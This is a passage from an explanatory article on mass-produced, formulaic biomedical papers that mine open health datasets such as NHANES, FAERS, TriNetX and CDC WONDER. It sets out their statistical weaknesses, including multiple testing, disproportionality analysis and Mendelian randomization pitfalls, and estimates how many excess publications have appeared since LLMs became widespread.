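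Ma and Li also divided people into subgroups by 11 characteristics, from sex to drinking, which makes at least 22 groups. Among people aged 29 to 39, higher vitamin D did go with lower odds of depression after full adjustment (p = 0.03), and this became the main result. If vitamin D had no link to depression in any of the 22 groups, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95^22, or about 68%. The real chance is somewhat lower because the same people appear in several groups. Ma and Li also found a significant difference between age groups, but that was one of 11 such comparisons.

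The abstract goes further and claims that vitamin D supplementation "tended to show a lower rate of depression" at this age. But the main analysis compared people by the vitamin D levels in their blood, not by whether they took supplements. None of this is evidence of a paper mill, since subgroup analyses and overstated claims about them are both common in medical research.

Maupin and colleagues consider the link unsound. They point to another NHANES analysis in which the link disappeared after adjustment for diet quality and food security (reliable access to enough food). They found three simple papers that reported a link and only this one analysis that accounted for those factors. The three papers had 30 citations in total, and the more thorough analysis had two. A reader from another field might reasonably assume that the majority was right.

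Ma and Li may still have been right about young adults, even though their analysis gives little reason to believe it. In *Low Vitamin D Concentration Is Associated with Increased Depression Risk in Adults* (2024), Hollinshead, Piaskowski and Chen drew a diagram of what might affect both vitamin D and depression, and used it to decide to adjust for diet. After that adjustment, higher vitamin D was still associated with less depression in adults aged 20 to 44, most strongly in pregnant women. They left food security out of the final model because they thought it influenced vitamin D only through diet.

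Both papers used the surveys from 2007 to 2018. Hollinshead and colleagues explained that the laboratory measured vitamin D the same way throughout those years, but Ma and Li gave no such reason. Ma and Li also dropped everyone with missing data on any of a long list of variables. This left them with fewer adults of all ages than the 11,337 Hollinshead and colleagues had from a much narrower age range.

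Adjusting for more variables isn't always better. Ma and Li adjusted for trouble sleeping, which is a symptom of depression and an item on the questionnaire. Adjusting for a symptom can hide a real link. Suchak and colleagues are right that depression has many causes, but fixing a single-factor study requires thinking about what causes what, not just adding every available variable.

Other NHANES studies also disagree. According to the systematic review *Vitamin D and depression in adults*, a 2010 study found no significant relationship between vitamin D and depression after adjustment for lifestyle. Another, using data from later surveys, found that people with a deficiency had 54% higher odds of depressive symptoms. Someone could cite NHANES in support of either answer.

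### How often a positive finding is true

Critics of formulaic papers often rely on an argument that is much older than LLMs. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gave a formula for the share of significant findings that are true. He called it the positive predictive value, or PPV:

PPV = (1 − β)R / (R − βR + α)

R is the ratio of real links to false ones among all the links that researchers test. The study's power, 1 − β, is its chance of detecting a real link. The significance threshold, α, is normally 0.05.

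Suppose researchers test 1,100 pairs of variables, of which 100 have a real link and 1,000 don't, so R is 0.1. With 80% power, they detect 80 of the real links. They also get 50 false positives, which is 5% of the 1,000 pairs with no link. Of the 130 significant findings, 80, or 62%, are true.

The atlas by Patel and colleagues suggests that an R of 0.1 is plausible for NHANES. They tested 123,774 pairs together, and 12% passed the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, so about one pair in nine seems to have a real link. But a link counts as real here if two things go together in the US population for any reason. Pairs in which one thing causes the other must be much rarer, and if R is 0.01, the PPV falls to 14%.

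The calculation so far assumes that everyone analyses the data honestly and reports everything. Ioannidis added a quantity, u, for the share of otherwise negative analyses that end up as positive findings because of bias, such as choosing convenient survey years. If u is 0.3 for the same 1,100 pairs, researchers also report 6 of the 20 real links they would have missed and 285 of the 950 false ones that would have come out negative. They then have 421 findings, of which 86, or about 20%, are true. Ioannidis gives the same percentage for exploratory epidemiology with good power and an R of 0.1.

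Nobody has measured u for NHANES papers. It might be close to zero for a careful epidemiologist with a fixed plan, but it could be far above 0.3 for someone who lets an AI agent try every run of years until one works. We therefore can't use the formula to calculate what share of formulaic papers is wrong, although based on the formula it seems quite likely that most of those produced by a blind search are.

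A result isn't much more likely to be correct because several near-identical papers report it. The six papers on oxidative balance and kidney disease are not six independent confirmations, because they draw on the same survey and probably share many participants. If an unmeasured factor biased the first paper's result, it will have biased the other five as well.

### How many tests should count?

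The figure of 13 surviving depression papers depends on the number of hypotheses, which Suchak and colleagues had to choose somewhat arbitrarily. They used 28, one for each finding they had identified, and they say the true number of tests is impossible to determine.

One could reasonably object that 28 is far too many tests to correct for. If a psychiatrist has good grounds to suspect cadmium and tests only cadmium, the result arguably shouldn't become weaker because 27 other researchers tested something else. Statisticians call a set of tests that need a joint correction a "family", and they have argued for decades about which tests belong in the same family.

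Thompson, Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets*, give the best answer to the psychiatrist. They argue that a new author or a later date doesn't create a new family of tests. If it did, a researcher could avoid correcting for multiple tests by waiting between them or by giving each one to a different colleague. They accept that a separate question can justify a separate family, but the author has to explain why the question is separate. Few people who write formulaic papers could do this convincingly, because only the variables change from one paper to the next.

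Thompson and colleagues used a public set of brain scans to show how much the number of significant findings depends on which tests are corrected for together. They tested 68 measurements of the brain's outer layer against 182 measures of behaviour, 12,376 tests in all. When they corrected for all the tests together, two findings were significant. When they treated each behaviour as a separate study with its own correction, 30 or 44 were significant, depending on the method. They think that most of the additional findings are false, though they had no independent way to check.

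But 28 could also be far too few. The team selected papers that reported significant results, so the list leaves out every test that failed, and nobody knows how many did. If people had tried 700 predictors of depression and published the 28 best, the adjusted value for inflammatory bowel disease would be 0.77 instead of 0.017, and a result would need a p-value of around 0.0001 to stay significant after the adjustment.

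The choice of correction matters just as much. The more common Benjamini–Hochberg method leaves out c(m) but is otherwise the same. All 28 papers would have passed it, because any list made up only of p-values below 0.05 does. Suchak and colleagues had a good reason to use the stricter version, since NHANES variables are correlated, but "13 of 28" is better read as an illustration than as a measurement.

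Failing the correction doesn't show that a finding is false. Two of the 28 papers examined physical activity. The 2022 paper passed and the 2024 paper failed, although they used the same survey programme and addressed much the same question. The 2024 result was too weak to be convincing by itself. The muscle mass finding narrowly missed the threshold, at 0.059, and might pass in a larger sample.

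Thompson and colleagues suggest a rule for future papers that lowers the significance threshold with each test on a dataset, so that the threshold for the tenth test would be 0.05 / 10. The rule would be easy to apply if the number of earlier tests were known, but nobody knows it for NHANES. They also discuss a more radical option, which is to treat all reuse of open data as exploratory. A significant result would then be a suggestion for someone to test elsewhere, and the number of other tests on the dataset would matter much less.

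### The case for exploratory research

Researchers need to explore. Many useful discoveries began when somebody noticed an unexpected pattern, and a public dataset lets people without a laboratory or a large grant look for one. Ide and Nakayama (2026) made this case in a letter to the *Journal of Epidemiology*, *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*. They accept that the surge in formulaic papers is a problem, but they worry that journals will overreact. They mention that *PLOS One* went from rejecting 40% of such papers to 94%, which they think seems high. They also argue that frequent reuse can be a sign that a dataset is good.

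Ide and Nakayama are most persuasive when they argue that it is hard to tell a dishonest author from one who lacks training. They warn that treating untrained authors as dishonest could discourage ambitious newcomers. Suchak and colleagues would presumably agree, since they refused to attribute individual papers to paper mills.

In a reply in the same issue, *Beyond “Epidemiological Alchemy” in the Era of Open Data and Generative AI*, Katanoda and Goto (2026) agree that open data and AI can help early-career researchers, especially those who don't speak English as a first language. But they say research with open data is easy to start and difficult to do well. The people who collected the data rarely had the new question in mind, and others have often asked the obvious questions already. Katanoda and Goto advise beginners to start with a good question and then look for data that can answer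 it. Their journal accepts submissions based on open data but desk-rejects many of them.

Others think the restrictions are fair even to honest users. Rumi Chunara of New York University, whose own work sometimes uses public data, called the new policies reasonable, according to NYU Tandon's *Journals and Publishers Crack Down on Research From Open Health Data Sets*. Maupin, Spick and Geifman add that leaving a dataset unprotected also harms careful researchers, who will find it harder to publish work that uses the dataset once it has a bad reputation.

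The critics have the stronger argument, mainly because most formulaic papers are poor exploratory research. Exploratory studies should report how many associations they tested. The atlas by Patel and colleagues is also a blind search of NHANES, and far larger than any a paper mill is likely to report, but the team reported every test and corrected for all of them. They also checked whether results appeared in more than one survey. Of the links that passed the Bonferroni correction, 41% were significant at the 0.05 level in at least two surveys, compared with 0.8% of those that passed neither of the team's two corrections.

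Readers can use that atlas to see which ideas failed and to decide what to study next. A paper that reports only the one pair that worked leaves out that information, whether it came from an untrained newcomer or a paper mill, so a journal can reject it without having to decide who wrote it.

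## The main types of formulaic biomedical paper

NHANES isn't the only dataset that attracts formulaic papers. Spick and colleagues counted the papers that mention each of 36 health and biomedical datasets. For nine of them, including NHANES, the number in 2025 was well above what earlier trends predicted. Titles had also become more alike, and in the other eight datasets certain words now turn up more often:

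| Dataset | Title word | Share of titles, 2022 | Share of titles, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC WONDER (US death records) | trends | 19.7% | 68.8% |
| FAERS (US drug side-effect reports) | safety | 7.3% | 20.2% |
| FinnGen (Finnish genetic data) | causal | 17.1% | 30.7% |
| Global Burden of Disease (health estimates) | regional | 8.2% | 22.4% |
| MIMIC (US intensive care records) | retrospective | 9.4% | 22.8% |
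| CHARLS (Chinese survey of ageing) | index | 2.3% | 14.3% |
| TriNetX (commercial hospital records) | matched | 4.4% | 16.5% |
| UK Biobank (British health data) | risk | 28.5% | 32.5% |

In genomics, which the team used for comparison, no word's share changed by more than 2.5 percentage points. UK Biobank's titles changed only slightly more than that, so they show much less sign of a template. The Biobank has also released new data over the years, which would have led to more papers anyway. A template seems to be the only likely explanation for how much the CDC WONDER titles changed in three years.

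### Mendelian randomization

Mendelian randomization uses inherited genetic variants to estimate whether a trait causes a disease. Parents pass on their variants more or less at random, and falling ill doesn't change them. If people who inherit a tendency to high LDL cholesterol also get more heart disease, it is unlikely that the disease raised their cholesterol or that a bad diet caused both. According to *Reclaiming mendelian randomization from the deluge of papers and misleading findings* (Stender, Gellert-Kristensen and Davey Smith, 2024), the method reproduced the benefit of LDL-lowering drugs such as statins and correctly predicted that raising HDL cholesterol or vitamin D would not help in the same way.

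Most of the mass-produced papers use two-sample Mendelian randomization, which takes a variant's effect on the trait from one study and its effect on the disease from another. The author doesn't need individual records, because researchers have posted summary results from thousands of genome-wide association studies, which test huge numbers of variants against a trait. UK Biobank and FinnGen restrict access to individual data, but their summary results are open. The author downloads two sets of results and analyzes them with a free software package.

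For a single variant, the calculation is one division:

effect of trait on disease = effect of variant on disease / effect of variant on trait

If a variant raises body mass index by 0.1 units and the log odds of asthma by 0.02, the estimated effect is 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2 log odds per unit of body mass index, or about 22% higher odds of asthma. The software averages such estimates over many variants. The title will be something like "Causal effect of A on B: a two-sample Mendelian randomization study", and the stated conclusion will be that A causes B.

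The division gives an answer even if its assumptions are false. It assumes that the variant affects the trait, that it is no more common in people whose risk differs for another reason, such as their ancestry, and that it influences the disease only through the trait. If this variant also makes people more likely to smoke, part of the 0.02 comes from smoking, but the formula attributes all of it to weight. The software can test for such other routes, but those tests need assumptions of their own and are a poor substitute for knowing what the gene does.

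Even the link between variant and trait can be false. Geneticists normally require a p-value below 0.00000005, which is 0.05 divided by a million. If too few variants pass, an author can relax the threshold to 0.00001, but about ten in every million variants unrelated to the trait would then pass by chance. *Addressing the credibility crisis in Mendelian randomization* lists a bad choice of variants among five pitfalls, along with asking an inappropriate question and not examining the findings closely enough.

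Stender and colleagues want editors to reject any paper that reports only a two-sample analysis. They argue that such results are in effect already published, because anyone can look up every combination of trait and disease within minutes in OpenGWAS, a public collection of summary results. Together, the three were getting more than 30 requests a week to review these papers, and they wrote a standard rejection for other reviewers to copy. The criticism comes from within the field, as one of the three, George Davey Smith, co-wrote the first long account of the method in 2003.

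The rule may be slightly too strict, because a researcher who chooses variants for biological reasons adds something that a website calculating every combination automatically can't. But that researcher will usually have other evidence to report, and the rule only applies to papers that have none.

A sound study starts from genetic variants whose biology is understood and compares its result with trials or other evidence. It should also include negative controls, which are outcomes that the trait can't affect. Noordam (2024) cites the HDL result as an advance that didn't need an expensive trial.

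Two widely cited studies of vitamin D applied a complex new form of Mendelian randomization to individual records from UK Biobank, and suggested that more vitamin D would substantially reduce deaths. When other researchers later tried the method on negative controls, it wrongly indicated that vitamin D affects people's age and sex. One journal retracted its study and published a replacement that found no benefit, and the other published an expression of concern. These were not template papers, and few reviewers could have spotted the problem. The misleading studies have received roughly ten times as many citations as the conventional ones that found no benefit.

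### Drug-safety signals

Patients and doctors in the US can report suspected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and drug manufacturers must report them. The reports used to go into the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). In 2026 the FDA replaced it with a combined system called AEMS, which publishes reports as they arrive instead of every quarter. Faster publication makes the data more useful to all its users, including people who mass-produce papers.

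The template is disproportionality analysis. An author chooses a drug, counts its side-effect reports with a free tool such as OpenVigil, and lists the side effects that make up a larger share of its reports than of other drugs' reports. A typical title is "Safety of drug A: a real-world disproportionality analysis of FAERS". Regulators and drug companies used to run most of these analyses, according to *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, and they would treat a result as something to investigate. *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that over 66% of published papers over-interpret their findings. Some claim that the drug caused the side effect, and others calculate a risk from the reports alone or give doctors advice that the results can't justify.

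The FDA warns against most of this on its page about AEMS. A report doesn't establish that the drug caused the event, which may have come from the patient's illness or another medicine. Many reports are duplicates or incomplete, and their contents are not necessarily verified. The reports also can't show how common a side effect is, because they leave out people who took the drug without problems and people who had the side effect but didn't report it.

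### How publicity changes a reporting odds ratio

The usual measure is the reporting odds ratio (ROR). Take an invented drug with 10,000 reports, ten of which mention hair loss:

| | Hair loss | Anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Invented drug | 10 | 9,990 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 999,000 |

The ROR divides the odds of hair loss among the drug's reports by the odds among all the others:

ROR = (10 / 9,990) / (1,000 / 999,000) = 1.0

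Hair loss is no more common in this drug's reports than in the other reports, so there is no signal. Suppose 500 of the 500,000 people who took the drug lost hair that year, and only ten of those 500 (2%) reported it to the FDA.

Then a television programme blames the drug for hair loss. The next year another 500 out of 500,000 users lose hair, but now 10% of them report it. If nothing else changes, the year's table has 50 in the first cell instead of 10:

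ROR = (50 / 9,990) / (1,000 / 999,000) = 5.0

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.8 to 6.6, so an author could publish a highly significant fivefold signal even though the risk was one in 1,000 in both years.

The ratio can also be misleadingly low. If the programme had been about nausea and had doubled the drug's other reports to 19,980, the ROR for hair loss would have fallen to 0.5, and the drug would have appeared to protect against hair loss.

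Real publicity can have a larger effect than this. In New Zealand, there were about 6 reports a month on the antidepressant venlafaxine before any media coverage of a switch to a generic version. The number rose to about 79 a month during four months of television coverage, according to *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*. Some of the people behind these reports may really have felt worse, because expecting a side effect can bring it on.

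### Semaglutide and panic attacks

*Semaglutide and Panic Attacks* (Melamed, Parsi‐Zahabi and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same problem with semaglutide, the diabetes and weight-loss drug sold as Ozempic and Wegovy. In FAERS, 87 of the 33,267 reports for semaglutide were of panic attacks, compared with 28 of the 54,282 for dulaglutide, a similar diabetes drug. This gives an ROR of 5.1, and a template paper might have reported only that.

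The team then adjusted for age, sex and the reason for taking the drug, which reduced the ratio to 2.8. In July 2023 European regulators began a much-publicised review of psychiatric side effects in this class of drugs. When the team used only reports from before that month, the adjusted ratio was 1.4 and no longer significant. Panic attacks appeared in 6.7 of every 10,000 semaglutide reports in 2018–2022 and in 42.0 of every 10,000 in 2023–2024.

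Publicity is a convincing explanation for most of the increase, but the early reports don't rule out a real effect. Their confidence interval, 0.69 to 2.75, includes more than a doubling. The adjustment was also rough, since half of the semaglutide reports gave no age, and more than half gave neither diabetes nor weight as the reason for treatment.

For this reason, Melamed and colleagues also reviewed 12 other studies, and the trials and cohort studies among them showed no consistent increase in panic attacks or anxiety. The FDA also combined results from 91 placebo-controlled trials, which included 107,910 patients, and found no increase in suicidal thoughts or in other psychiatric problems such as anxiety, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA moves to strike suicide risk warnings from 3 GLP-1s* (2026). It also ran a cohort study of more than 2.2 million people who had just started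 treatment. In January 2026, the FDA asked manufacturers to remove the suicide warning from the drugs that carried it (FDA, 2026).

Researchers should generally treat a signal in side-effect reports as a question, read the individual reports, and then try to answer it with a study that records how many people took the drug. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a review of the method, calls the reports irreplaceable for quickly detecting rare and unpredictable reactions, which a trial of a few thousand people could easily miss.

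Fusaroli and colleagues helped write READUS-PV, a checklist under which authors should justify their choice of comparison and explain whether they read individual cases. It should make honest papers clearer, but it is less likely to stop a paper mill, because an LLM can fill in a checklist. The developers used ChatGPT 3.5 to draft their own examples of good reporting, then corrected them.

### Trends in deaths and disease

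CDC WONDER is a public website that gives US death rates by cause, year, age, sex, race and state, based on death certificates. To write a trend paper, an author picks a cause of death, downloads the yearly rates and puts them into Joinpoint, a free program that finds the years in which a trend changed direction or speed. Spick and colleagues found that most of the WONDER studies used Joinpoint and the same sequence of steps. A typical title is "Trends in A-related mortality among US adults, 1999–2020: a CDC WONDER analysis".

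The numbers in such a paper are usually correct because they come from the government, but the author's explanations for them are less reliable. A death certificate has little or nothing about the person's diet, smoking or medical care, so an author who blames a rise on obesity or poor access to doctors is guessing. A rise may also occur because doctors mention a disease on more certificates. Suppose 1,000 people with Parkinson's disease die every year, and doctors mention the disease on 500 of the death certificates at first and on 600 a few years later. "Parkinson's-related mortality" has gone up by 20%, even though the same number of people with the disease died each year.

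Papers based on the Global Burden of Disease study have a similar form but a less obvious flaw. This large international project estimates how much illness and death each disease causes in nearly every country. Anyone can download the estimates, and an author can then compare regions, calculate an annual rate of change and perhaps project it forward. The paper's title is usually close to "Global, regional and national burden of A, 1990–2021".

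The flaw is that many of these figures are estimates rather than measurements. Where a country has poor records, the project fills the gaps with models that use information from similar countries and predictors such as income and education. If a paper then reports that a disease is more common in poorer countries, the result may partly reflect an assumption of the model. Calculating a trend from the estimates doesn't add information about countries where cases weren't counted.

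Both sources are very useful for questions that suit them. Death certificates are one of the main ways the US tracks drug overdoses, and a health ministry without good records of its own may have nothing better for planning than the Global Burden of Disease estimates. A sound trend study would explain why the cause of death needed attention, check whether the way it was coded or recorded had changed, and check whether independent data, such as hospital admissions, showed the same pattern. If it used modelled estimates, it would also report their uncertainty and how much local data went into them.

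### Intensive care records and surveys of ageing

MIMIC contains detailed records of patients at a hospital in Boston, many of them in intensive care. Outsiders have to apply for approval to use it, and many evidently do. The formulaic papers relate a blood test result, or more often the ratio of two results, to the chance of dying. A typical title is "Association between the A-to-B ratio and mortality in patients with sepsis: a retrospective study of the MIMIC-IV database". The authors conclude that the ratio is a cheap and simple marker that could help doctors identify patients at risk.

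If patients routinely have 20 blood tests, an author can make ratios from 190 pairs of tests and try each one in sepsis, stroke, heart failure and so on. Many of these ratios will predict death because they reflect how ill the patient is. Albumin, a protein in the blood, tends to fall in severe illness, so dividing almost any test result by albumin gives a number that is higher in sicker patients. The association is real but of little use to intensive care doctors, who already know which patients are very ill.

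To be useful, the ratio would have to add predictive information to the severity scores that hospitals already calculate, and work at other hospitals. A sound study would test both. It could develop a prediction in MIMIC, which is detailed and well suited to this work, and check it in the eICU database, which covers many American hospitals.

CHARLS, the China Health and Retirement Longitudinal Study, interviews the same people, aged 45 and over, every few years. Papers that use it follow a template closer to the NHANES one, such as "Association between the A index and risk of B in middle-aged and older adults: evidence from CHARLS". The index usually combines a few measurements, such as blood fats and waist size, and the authors claim it can help predict or prevent the disease.

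CHARLS follows the same people over time, so unlike NHANES it can show whether a high index came before an illness. It still can't show that lowering the index would prevent the illness, because people with a high index may also be poorer or less active. Many of the diagnoses are also based on what participants remember a doctor telling them, so someone who never sees a doctor may count as healthy for years. A better study would use the repeated visits to test whether a change in the index comes before a change in health, account for people who drop out, and try to repeat the result in one of the similar surveys in the US and Europe.

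### Matched cohorts from TriNetX

TriNetX is a company that pools electronic medical records from hospitals and other healthcare organisations. By September 2024, academic users could search more than 150 million records, according to *A comprehensive review of methodologies and application to use the real-world data*. Only people at participating institutions have access, so the authors differ from those in most of this literature. Joelving (2026) reported in *Medical students are using a popular research tool*, an investigation by *Science* and Retraction Watch, that most TriNetX papers come from US medical schools and that the lead author is often a doctor in training. A publication helps trainees when they apply for a hospital post.

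The user defines two groups in an online dashboard, such as people who took drug A and people who took drug B, and chooses an outcome. In a step called propensity score matching, the software estimates from each patient's recorded history how likely they were to get drug A, then pairs A users with B users who had a similar likelihood. The dashboard compares the matched groups, and the result might be published as "Drug A versus drug B and the risk of C: a propensity-matched cohort study using TriNetX". The paper claims that one drug is safer or works better.

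Matching is a good method, but it can only balance recorded characteristics. TriNetX's own *Study Design Publishing Strategy Guide* warns that a missing code doesn't always mean a missing condition. In the company's Latin American network, only 0.02% of more than 20 million records show nicotine dependence, although surveys suggest the figure should be around 11%. Matching patients there on smoking would count nearly all the smokers as non-smokers.

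The speed also makes selective reporting easier. A user who dislikes one result can change the age range or the follow-up period and rerun the analysis almost immediately. Joshua Wang, a neuroscientist at Taipei Tzu Chi Hospital, told Joelving he feared that in ten years the literature would be one in which "everything is just associated with everything".

Medical schools see TriNetX as a way to teach research. The UCR School of Medicine (2025), in California, runs a TriNetX bootcamp and a required course where small teams do publishable studies without a large grant. Lisa Howley of the Association of American Medical Colleges told Joelving that students have to learn research by doing it. That is reasonable, but the problem is that hospitals reward publication, even though students could learn just as much from an unpublished study.

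### Have the authors seen the data?

Many journals require authors to sign a statement that they could see all of a study's data and that they vouch for the analysis. In August 2026, three researchers in Cleveland argued in Retraction Watch's *The uncomfortable truth an explosion of papers reveals* that people who use only the TriNetX dashboard can't truthfully sign it. One of them, the biostatistician Stephen Rhodes, had co-written TriNetX papers before he thought about the issue.

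Dashboard users see totals and estimates but no individual records. The company decides how to translate between coding systems and handle contradictory entries, and neither authors nor readers can inspect its code. Hospitals also keep adding records, so the same analysis may give a different answer later, even for the person who first ran it. *Is "Full Access to All the Data" Necessary?* (June 2026) says that up to 100 articles in the JAMA family of journals contain a false statement of full access to all the data.

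On its website, TriNetX advertises "findings that are reproducible" and "processes that are auditable". Users can also request individual records, but Rhodes and the others say most studies they see, including some in leading journals, rely on the dashboard.

The three researchers are clearly right that authors who haven't seen the records shouldn't sign a declaration that they have. They suggest writing "The authors did not have access to the data for this study" instead. They would prefer journals to refuse dashboard studies altogether, but the case for that is less clear. Researchers who use OpenSAFELY, a British system for analysing patient records, don't see individual records either, but they write their own code and the system makes it public. The secrecy of TriNetX's code therefore seems a more serious objection than the hidden records.

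A dashboard study can still be fairly careful. *Choosing real-world data for clinical and epidemiological research* recommends using hospitals with more uniform records, defining the follow-up period clearly and repeating the analysis under different assumptions. *Comparative effectiveness of tirzepatide versus GLP-1 receptor agonists*, a 2026 TriNetX study of blood clots, has the usual kind of title, but there is no reason to think it was mass-produced. Its authors checked several unrelated conditions as negative controls and found no difference between the groups. They also acknowledged that they couldn't reliably tell how long patients had taken either drug, which is a serious gap in a drug comparison.

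### Letters and commentaries

Some formulaic papers are letters or short commentaries on recent articles, which need no dataset. Journals often publish these without peer review, and they count as publications on a CV. An LLM can write one from an abstract in seconds. The letter might praise the study, mention that the sample was small and call for more research in diverse populations. Its title is often just "Comment on" followed by the title of the original article. The author claims to have found a weakness or a new implication, but comments this general would fit hundreds of other studies. Someone who has read only the abstract also can't know whether the full article already addresses them.

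The best-known case is *Neurosurgical Review*. Letters, comments and editorials made up 58% of what it published from January to October 2024, up from 9% the year before, according to The Hospitalist (2025). Its editor-in-chief, Daniel Prevedello, announced that it would temporarily stop accepting letters and comments because so many were poor. Comments also made up 70% of the content of *Oral Oncology Reports* and nearly half of the *International Journal of Surgery Open*. These shares don't show how many of the pieces an LLM wrote, but it is difficult to explain the sudden increase at *Neurosurgical Review* without LLMs.

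Journals that charge for comments have some reason to tolerate so many formulaic letters. It would be a pity if other journals responded by abolishing letters, because a good one can correct the record faster than a new study can. Davey Smith's published criticisms of the vitamin D studies were only a page or two long each. A useful letter identifies a specific error or presents evidence the authors overlooked, giving them something definite to answer.

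### Quickly produced systematic reviews

A systematic review is supposed to find every study on a question, judge how reliable each one is and, where it makes sense, combine the results. This normally takes a team many months. An LLM can now suggest the question, write the search terms, summarise the abstracts and draft the text. 康 reported that researchers had found it easy to use ChatGPT or Claude to produce reviews with little content. A typical title is "Effect of A on B: a systematic review and meta-analysis", and such a paper claims to settle, or at least summarise, what the evidence shows.

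A fast review can't support that claim if nobody has read the studies properly. Combining results makes an estimate look more precise, but it doesn't remove a bias that the studies share. For example, a meta-analysis of the six overlapping NHANES papers on oxidative balance and kidney disease would repeat any error they share, with a narrower confidence interval. Fusaroli and colleagues also advise against casually adding reporting odds ratios to a meta-analysis of drug safety.

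Unnecessary reviews were common long before LLMs, which mainly make them easier to produce. By 2014 researchers were publishing more systematic reviews of trials than new randomised trials, according to an opinion piece on Doximity, a network for doctors.

AI could also help with good reviews, since screening thousands of abstracts is tedious. People still need to plan the review in advance and check each decision. The review in the semaglutide study is a reasonable model. Melamed and colleagues registered their plan publicly and searched three databases, and two people independently decided which studies to include. The team did not average the results into one number because the studies had different designs and measured different things.

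## How many mass-produced papers have been published

No database labels papers as mass-produced, so researchers measure them indirectly. They count all the papers that use a dataset and subtract the number predicted from earlier growth. They call the difference excess publications. For the datasets in the previous section, Spick and colleagues estimated 11,577 excess publications in 2025 alone.

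### Counting papers above the trend

The team picked 36 datasets from their own knowledge of the field. On 3 January 2026 they searched OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly publications, for articles from 2014 to 2025 that named one of the datasets in the title or abstract. They treated 2014–2022 as the period before LLMs had much effect, fitted a forecasting model to the counts from those years, and used it to predict the counts for 2023–2025.

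The model was an ARIMA(1,1,1), which forecasts a series of numbers from its own past. It works with the change from one year to the next instead of the total:

change this year = φ × change last year + θ × last year's error + this year's error

An "error" is the gap between the model's prediction and the actual count. Future errors are unknown, so the forecast treats them as zero. The software chooses the φ and θ that best fit the past counts. If a dataset went from 100 papers to 150, φ is 0.8, and the last prediction was exactly right, the forecast adds 40 papers in the first year, 32 in the second and about 26 in the third, bringing the count to about 248. The software also puts a 95% interval around the forecast that widens with each year ahead. Spick and colleagues flagged a dataset if its actual count for 2025 was above the interval.

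The analysis excluded four datasets with too few papers, and a fifth, the All of Us Research Program, because researchers had only recently gained access to it. For nine of the remaining 31, the number of papers rose above the interval projected from the earlier trend. If the intervals were accurate, chance alone would have pushed fewer than one of the 31 above its interval, on average.

The number of papers using the nine datasets rose from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025, counting each paper once even if it used more than one dataset. The forecast for 2025 was about 11,400, so roughly half of that year's papers were in excess of the forecast.

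The team used papers that mention "genomics" as a control. Genetics had many unreliable results years ago, and geneticists responded with measures that included much stricter significance thresholds. The number of genomics papers grew 1.4-fold between 2022 and 2025. At that rate, the nine datasets would have had about 10,700 papers in 2025, fairly close to the forecast.

### Where the authors work

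Spick and colleagues also looked at the affiliations of each paper's last-named author, who is usually the senior researcher. The table gives the growth of each dataset and the country that contributed most to it.

| Dataset | Growth in papers, 2022–2025 | Country with the largest increase | Affiliations in 2022 | Affiliations in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC WONDER | 17.4 times | Pakistan | 1 | 553 |
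| TriNetX | 8.0 times | United States | 205 | 1,309 |
| FAERS | 5.6 times | China | 102 | 843 |
| FinnGen | 5.5 times | China | 76 | 569 |
| Global Burden of Disease | 3.2 times | China | 427 | 2,389 |
| CHARLS | 2.9 times | China | 442 | 1,208 |
| NHANES | 2.4 times | China | 856 | 4,043 |
| UK Biobank | 2.3 times | China | 463 | 1,596 |
| MIMIC | 2.3 times | China | 381 | 1,017 |

China's share of the papers rose from 27% to 45%. Its annual output rose by 8,679 papers, more than half of the total increase. Output grew by a factor of 4.2 in China and 1.9 in the rest of the world. Even excluding China, the number of papers using these datasets grew faster than the number of genomics papers.

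The United States had the second-largest increase, with 2,408 papers, nearly half of which used TriNetX. Many of the TriNetX papers were for conferences. Pakistan was third with 708, most of which used CDC WONDER. Only people at member institutions can use TriNetX, which may be why doctors under similar pressure to publish in the two countries used different datasets.

A change in where papers come from is weak evidence of mass production by itself. A country that trains more researchers will publish more papers, and Chinese researchers have good reason to use CHARLS, a Chinese survey. But ordinary growth seems unlikely to explain why Pakistani affiliations on papers using a database of American death certificates rose from one to 553 in three years.

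### Problems with the forecast

The forecast uses only nine yearly counts. The software has to estimate φ, θ and the usual size of the errors from just eight year-to-year changes, so the 95% intervals are probably too narrow.

The problem is worst for new datasets. *Mapping TriNetX-Based Real-World Evidence Publications* (Hsieh, Lu and Koo, 2026) reports one TriNetX article from 2018 and 871 from 2025 in Web of Science, a different index. About half of the nine baseline years therefore contain almost no TriNetX articles. Part of the later growth must come from a new product gaining customers, helped by the pandemic, when researchers could use it to get quick answers about COVID-19. Spick and colleagues excluded All of Us, which grew 6.9 times, because it was too new, and they could have excluded TriNetX for much the same reason.

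Leaving it out would not change the total much. NHANES and the Global Burden of Disease matter far more, since affiliations in China alone rose by over 5,000 for those two datasets.

The model can also count too many papers as excess when growth is a steady percentage. In the example above, the number of papers using the dataset grew by 50% in a year. If it kept growing at that rate, it would reach 506 three years later, and the model would count 258 of those papers as excess although the growth rate had not changed. This could matter for any dataset whose use was already growing quickly before 2022. The problem seems less serious for the nine datasets combined, because the forecast allowed for growth of about 14% a year.

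Another possible flaw is the choice of 2022 as the last normal year. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, examined 1.2 million full-text papers in the health and life sciences. They found a jump in output in 2023, especially in Asia, but think it was probably a recovery from a slowdown the pandemic caused in 2022. If so, both the forecast and the growth figures start from a number that was too low.

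If the 2022 count for the nine datasets should have been a fifth higher, their paper count would have grown by a factor of 2.5 instead of 3.0, which is still far more than genomics. A recovery should also have lifted the other datasets, but the paper counts for half of all the datasets in the study grew by a factor of 1.2 or less. A recovery also can't explain why the counts for CDC WONDER and TriNetX accelerated most in 2025.

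### Are authors just naming their data more often?

The search only finds papers that name a dataset in the title or abstract. If authors used to mention NHANES only in the methods section and now put it in the title, the count goes up even if the number of papers using NHANES doesn't.

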